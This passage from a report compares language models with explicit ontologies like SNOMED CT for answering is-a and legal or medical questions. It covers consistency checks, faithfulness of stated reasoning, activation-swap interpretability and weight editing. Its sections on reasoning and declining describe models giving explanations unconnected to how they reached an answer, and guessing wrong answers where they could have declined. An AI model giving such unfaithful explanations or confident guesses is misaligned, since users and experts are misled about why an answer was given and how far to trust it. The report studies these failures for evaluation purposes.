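More than half of the errors would come from a tenth of the questions, so the tester should examine the siblings more closely.

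The test also needs a source of correct answers. Taking them from SNOMED CT requires the explicit ontology the model was supposed to replace, and would count a correct answer as wrong wherever SNOMED CT is missing the link. Experts can judge the answers instead. At one minute per answer, the speed of the reviewers in the earlier ontology study, 3,000 answers would take 50 hours. The result would apply only to the model and question wording tested, so a new version of the model would need a new test.

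### Repeating the question

Asking the model the same question several times is an easy check because it needs no answer key. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the model is very likely to give that answer, but it may have learned the answer from text that is wrong or out of date.

A model that learned the German rule on tenants' objections mainly from texts written before 2025 could give the old version every time. Similarly, Bombieri and colleagues found that, at temperature zero, wrong answers about medical codes were as consistent as right ones.

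Taking the most common of several answers can even increase the error rate. If the model gives the old rule 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority of five answers will be wrong 99% of the time. Voting helps when the right answer is the more likely one. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, the majority of five will be right 68% of the time.

Varying the question is a stronger test than repeating it. A tester can reword it, switch from multiple choice to an open question, or ask about a consequence of the answer, as in the three contradictory answers about gestational diabetes. Elhelo and colleagues argue that different forms of a question can draw on different weights, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between identical runs. Agreement still isn't proof, because the same outdated texts may have shaped every answer. In the tax study,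 agreement between a direct answer and a solver worked well as a check because the two methods seldom made the same mistake.

### Asking for the reasoning

A model can also write out its reasoning, and the result may look much like a derivation from Cyc. But Cyc's derivation consists of the steps that produced the conclusion, while a model's explanation is additional generated text, which is faithful only if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

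Tudor and colleagues argue, but do not test, that when a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the explanation may belong to a different answer or may be invented. Several results from law do show that a model does not always apply the rule it can state.

A model that can state a rule correctly may still fail to apply it. The clearest example comes from Huang and colleagues' study of replaced Chinese statutes, where the models usually knew which law governs past events but seldom applied it to actual cases. A user who asked one of them to explain the principle would probably have got a correct answer, with no warning that the model was about to apply the wrong law. Similarly, in Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases, models were better at finding contradictions when asked about them than at noticing them during a calculation.

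Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is probably more closely connected to the answer than an explanation written afterward. GPT-5 did much better on Korean cases governed by an old rule when it had more room to reason. This shows that the reasoning as a whole affects the answer, but not that each step does. In the German study of amended laws, GPT-5.1 often reached the right conclusion from memory but never gave fully correct reasoning.

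A tester can check an explanation by changing the facts it relies on. Suppose a model writes that a patient pays nothing for medicines because she injects insulin. If the tester changes the record so that she controls her diabetes by diet alone, the answer should change. If it stays the same, the stated reason did not determine it. The tester should also change details that the explanation leaves out, such as the patient's name or the order of the records, because those should not affect the answer.

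Even an unfaithful explanation can help an expert find a mistake. When DeepSeek-R1 quoted the wrong version of China's Securities Law, its explanation included the source's date, 1998, so a lawyer who read it could have caught the error. But the expert still has to check the reasons against the statute or the patient's record.

### Looking inside the model

If a model stored each is-a link in its own place, researchers could examine the link directly without relying on the model's answers or explanations. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how close they could get to such direct examination in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models whose weights anyone can download.

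Their method swaps part of a model's internal state between two questions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers looked for the part of these numbers that encodes what kind of thing a subject is:

1. They run the model on a text about Australia and record the numbers at the word "Australia".
2. They run it on "Amsterdam is an instance of" and replace part of the numbers at "Amsterdam" with the recorded ones.
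3. If that part encodes the type, the model should now answer "country" instead of "city".
4. They make the same replacement while asking which country Amsterdam belongs to. The answer should still be the Netherlands.

The fourth step matters because replacing all the numbers would also change the type, but only by turning Amsterdam into Australia. In a second task, the researchers swapped parent concepts, as in is-a links. They used only questions that the model answered correctly before any replacement, and they used a search procedure to find which part of the numbers to swap.

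The table shows some of the best results for Qwen3-8B on subjects not used in the search. The last row gives the scores the model would get without any changes.

| Task | Layers changed | Answer changed as intended | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of thing | 1 | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| Type of thing | 4 | 57.7% | 75.6% |
| Parent concept | 1 | 49.6% | 53.0% |
| Parent concept | 4 | 53.7% | 59.3% |
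| Either task | None | 0% | 100% |

The swaps changed about half of the target answers, so the researchers found numbers that influence how the model classifies things. But the swaps also disturbed between a quarter and nearly half of the other facts. Zhang and colleagues average the scores for changing the target answers and preserving the other facts, and the one-layer swap of parent concepts gets 51.3%. Doing nothing would get 50%, because it would change no answers and preserve every other fact. The two separate scores are therefore more informative than the average.

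The one-layer swaps also replaced the model's state along 2,048 of its 4,096 dimensions, so some damage to other facts is unsurprising. Smaller changes spread over four neighbouring layers worked better.

Results varied widely between concepts. Airports, countries and currencies, which have regular sets of properties, were among the easier concepts, while food, materials and biological processes were harder. Results also depended on the direction of the replacement. Replacing an animal's type with that of an academic journal scored 74.2% on the combined measure, but the reverse scored 19.4%.

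Zhang and colleagues conclude that a correct answer does not imply that the model has a separate internal mechanism for the corresponding axiom. Qwen3-8B answered 93.0% of the questions about parent concepts correctly before any swaps. The researchers leave open whether the model mixes these concepts with other facts or whether their search was too imprecise to separate them.

The test questions came from general sources such as Wikidata, so the figures may not carry over to medicine or law. The method also falls well short of an audit. It needs tens of thousands of examples with known answers to find a part worth swapping, and it shows where a classification influences the answer, not whether the classification is true. When a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders cannot use the method on that model.

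### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer when it lacks the answer leaves fewer errors for people to find. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. At launch, the set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a penalty for wrong answers (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Without a penalty, guessing can only raise a model's score, so developers have a reason to train it to attempt every question.

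The company's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model in October, at 4%.

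The table combines the published rates with each model's accuracy to show the results for 100 questions, because a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The last column uses unrounded numbers.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
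| GPT-6 Astra | September | 63 | 19 | 18 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 50 | 8 | 42 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |

In September, GPT-6 Astra gave more correct answers than Argon but also more wrong ones, and their overall scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a person has to look up every question that the model declines to answer. If an undetected error does five times as much harm as a look-up, Argon is better, with total harm per 100 questions equal to 80 look-ups, compared with about 113 for GPT-6 Astra. If an error does no more harm than a look-up, GPT-6 Astra is better, with a total of 37 compared with Argon's 50.

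The rates also depend on the questions. Between the two tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The same Argon model's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Newer models do not always guess less. On the earlier test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% in November, up from its predecessor's 50% in October.

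These questions cover a broad range of topics, so the rates do not show how often a model would guess about a rare disease or an amended statute. The wording of the prompt also matters, because some prompts, like the one in Born and colleagues' study, give a model no way to decline.

An explicit ontology marks the limits of its contents more clearly than a language model does. If nothing in the ontology establishes that one concept is a kind of another, a reasoner always returns "not entailed". A model's guess may look exactly like an answer it has learned well.

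### Correcting a mistake

Suppose an expert finds that a system does not classify osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of knee arthritis, one of the links missing from SNOMED CT. In an explicit ontology, an editor adds the link and reruns the reasoner, which also places everything below osteoarthritis of the knee under knee arthritis. A program can then list every is-a link that changed from the previous version, and the editor can check the list for unwanted changes.

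Cyc's developers also have a tool that flags existing statements that appear to contradict a new one. Often the old and new statements are both true, but in different contexts, such as different years, and the developer then records the context of each. The same approach would suit a statute whose old version still governs past events.

To make the same correction in a language model, a developer has to change its weights. Getting the corrected question right is only the first of several tests:

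| What to test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correction | Is osteoarthritis of the knee a kind of knee arthritis? | Yes |
| Another wording | Should a search for knee arthritis find patients with osteoarthritis of the knee? | Yes |
| A consequence | Is osteoarthritis of the left knee a kind of knee arthritis? | Yes |
| A neighbouring fact | Is osteoarthritis of the hip a kind of knee arthritis? | No |

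A model can pass any of these tests and fail the others.

Unrelated facts are also at risk. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained a model on new Gene Ontology codes, it lost many of those it had already learned. That training changed hundreds of facts at once, so correcting a single fact may do less damage. But Zhang and colleagues' swaps targeted one classification at a time and still disturbed many other facts about the same subject. The swaps lasted for only one answer and left the weights unchanged, so they are indirect evidence about permanent edits, but they suggest that it will be hard to change a concept's parent without affecting its other properties.

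Changes to an explicit ontology can also have side effects, as SNOMED CT's anatomy errors showed. But the reasoner computes all of these effects, so an editor can see them before releasing the new version.

A developer can ask a model the same questions before and after editing it and have a program pick out the answers that changed, so an expert has to judge only those. The developer would need about 3,000 randomly chosen questions to have a 95% chance of noticing a side effect that alters one answer in a thousand. The comparison would still miss changes in the answers to questions that weren't asked.
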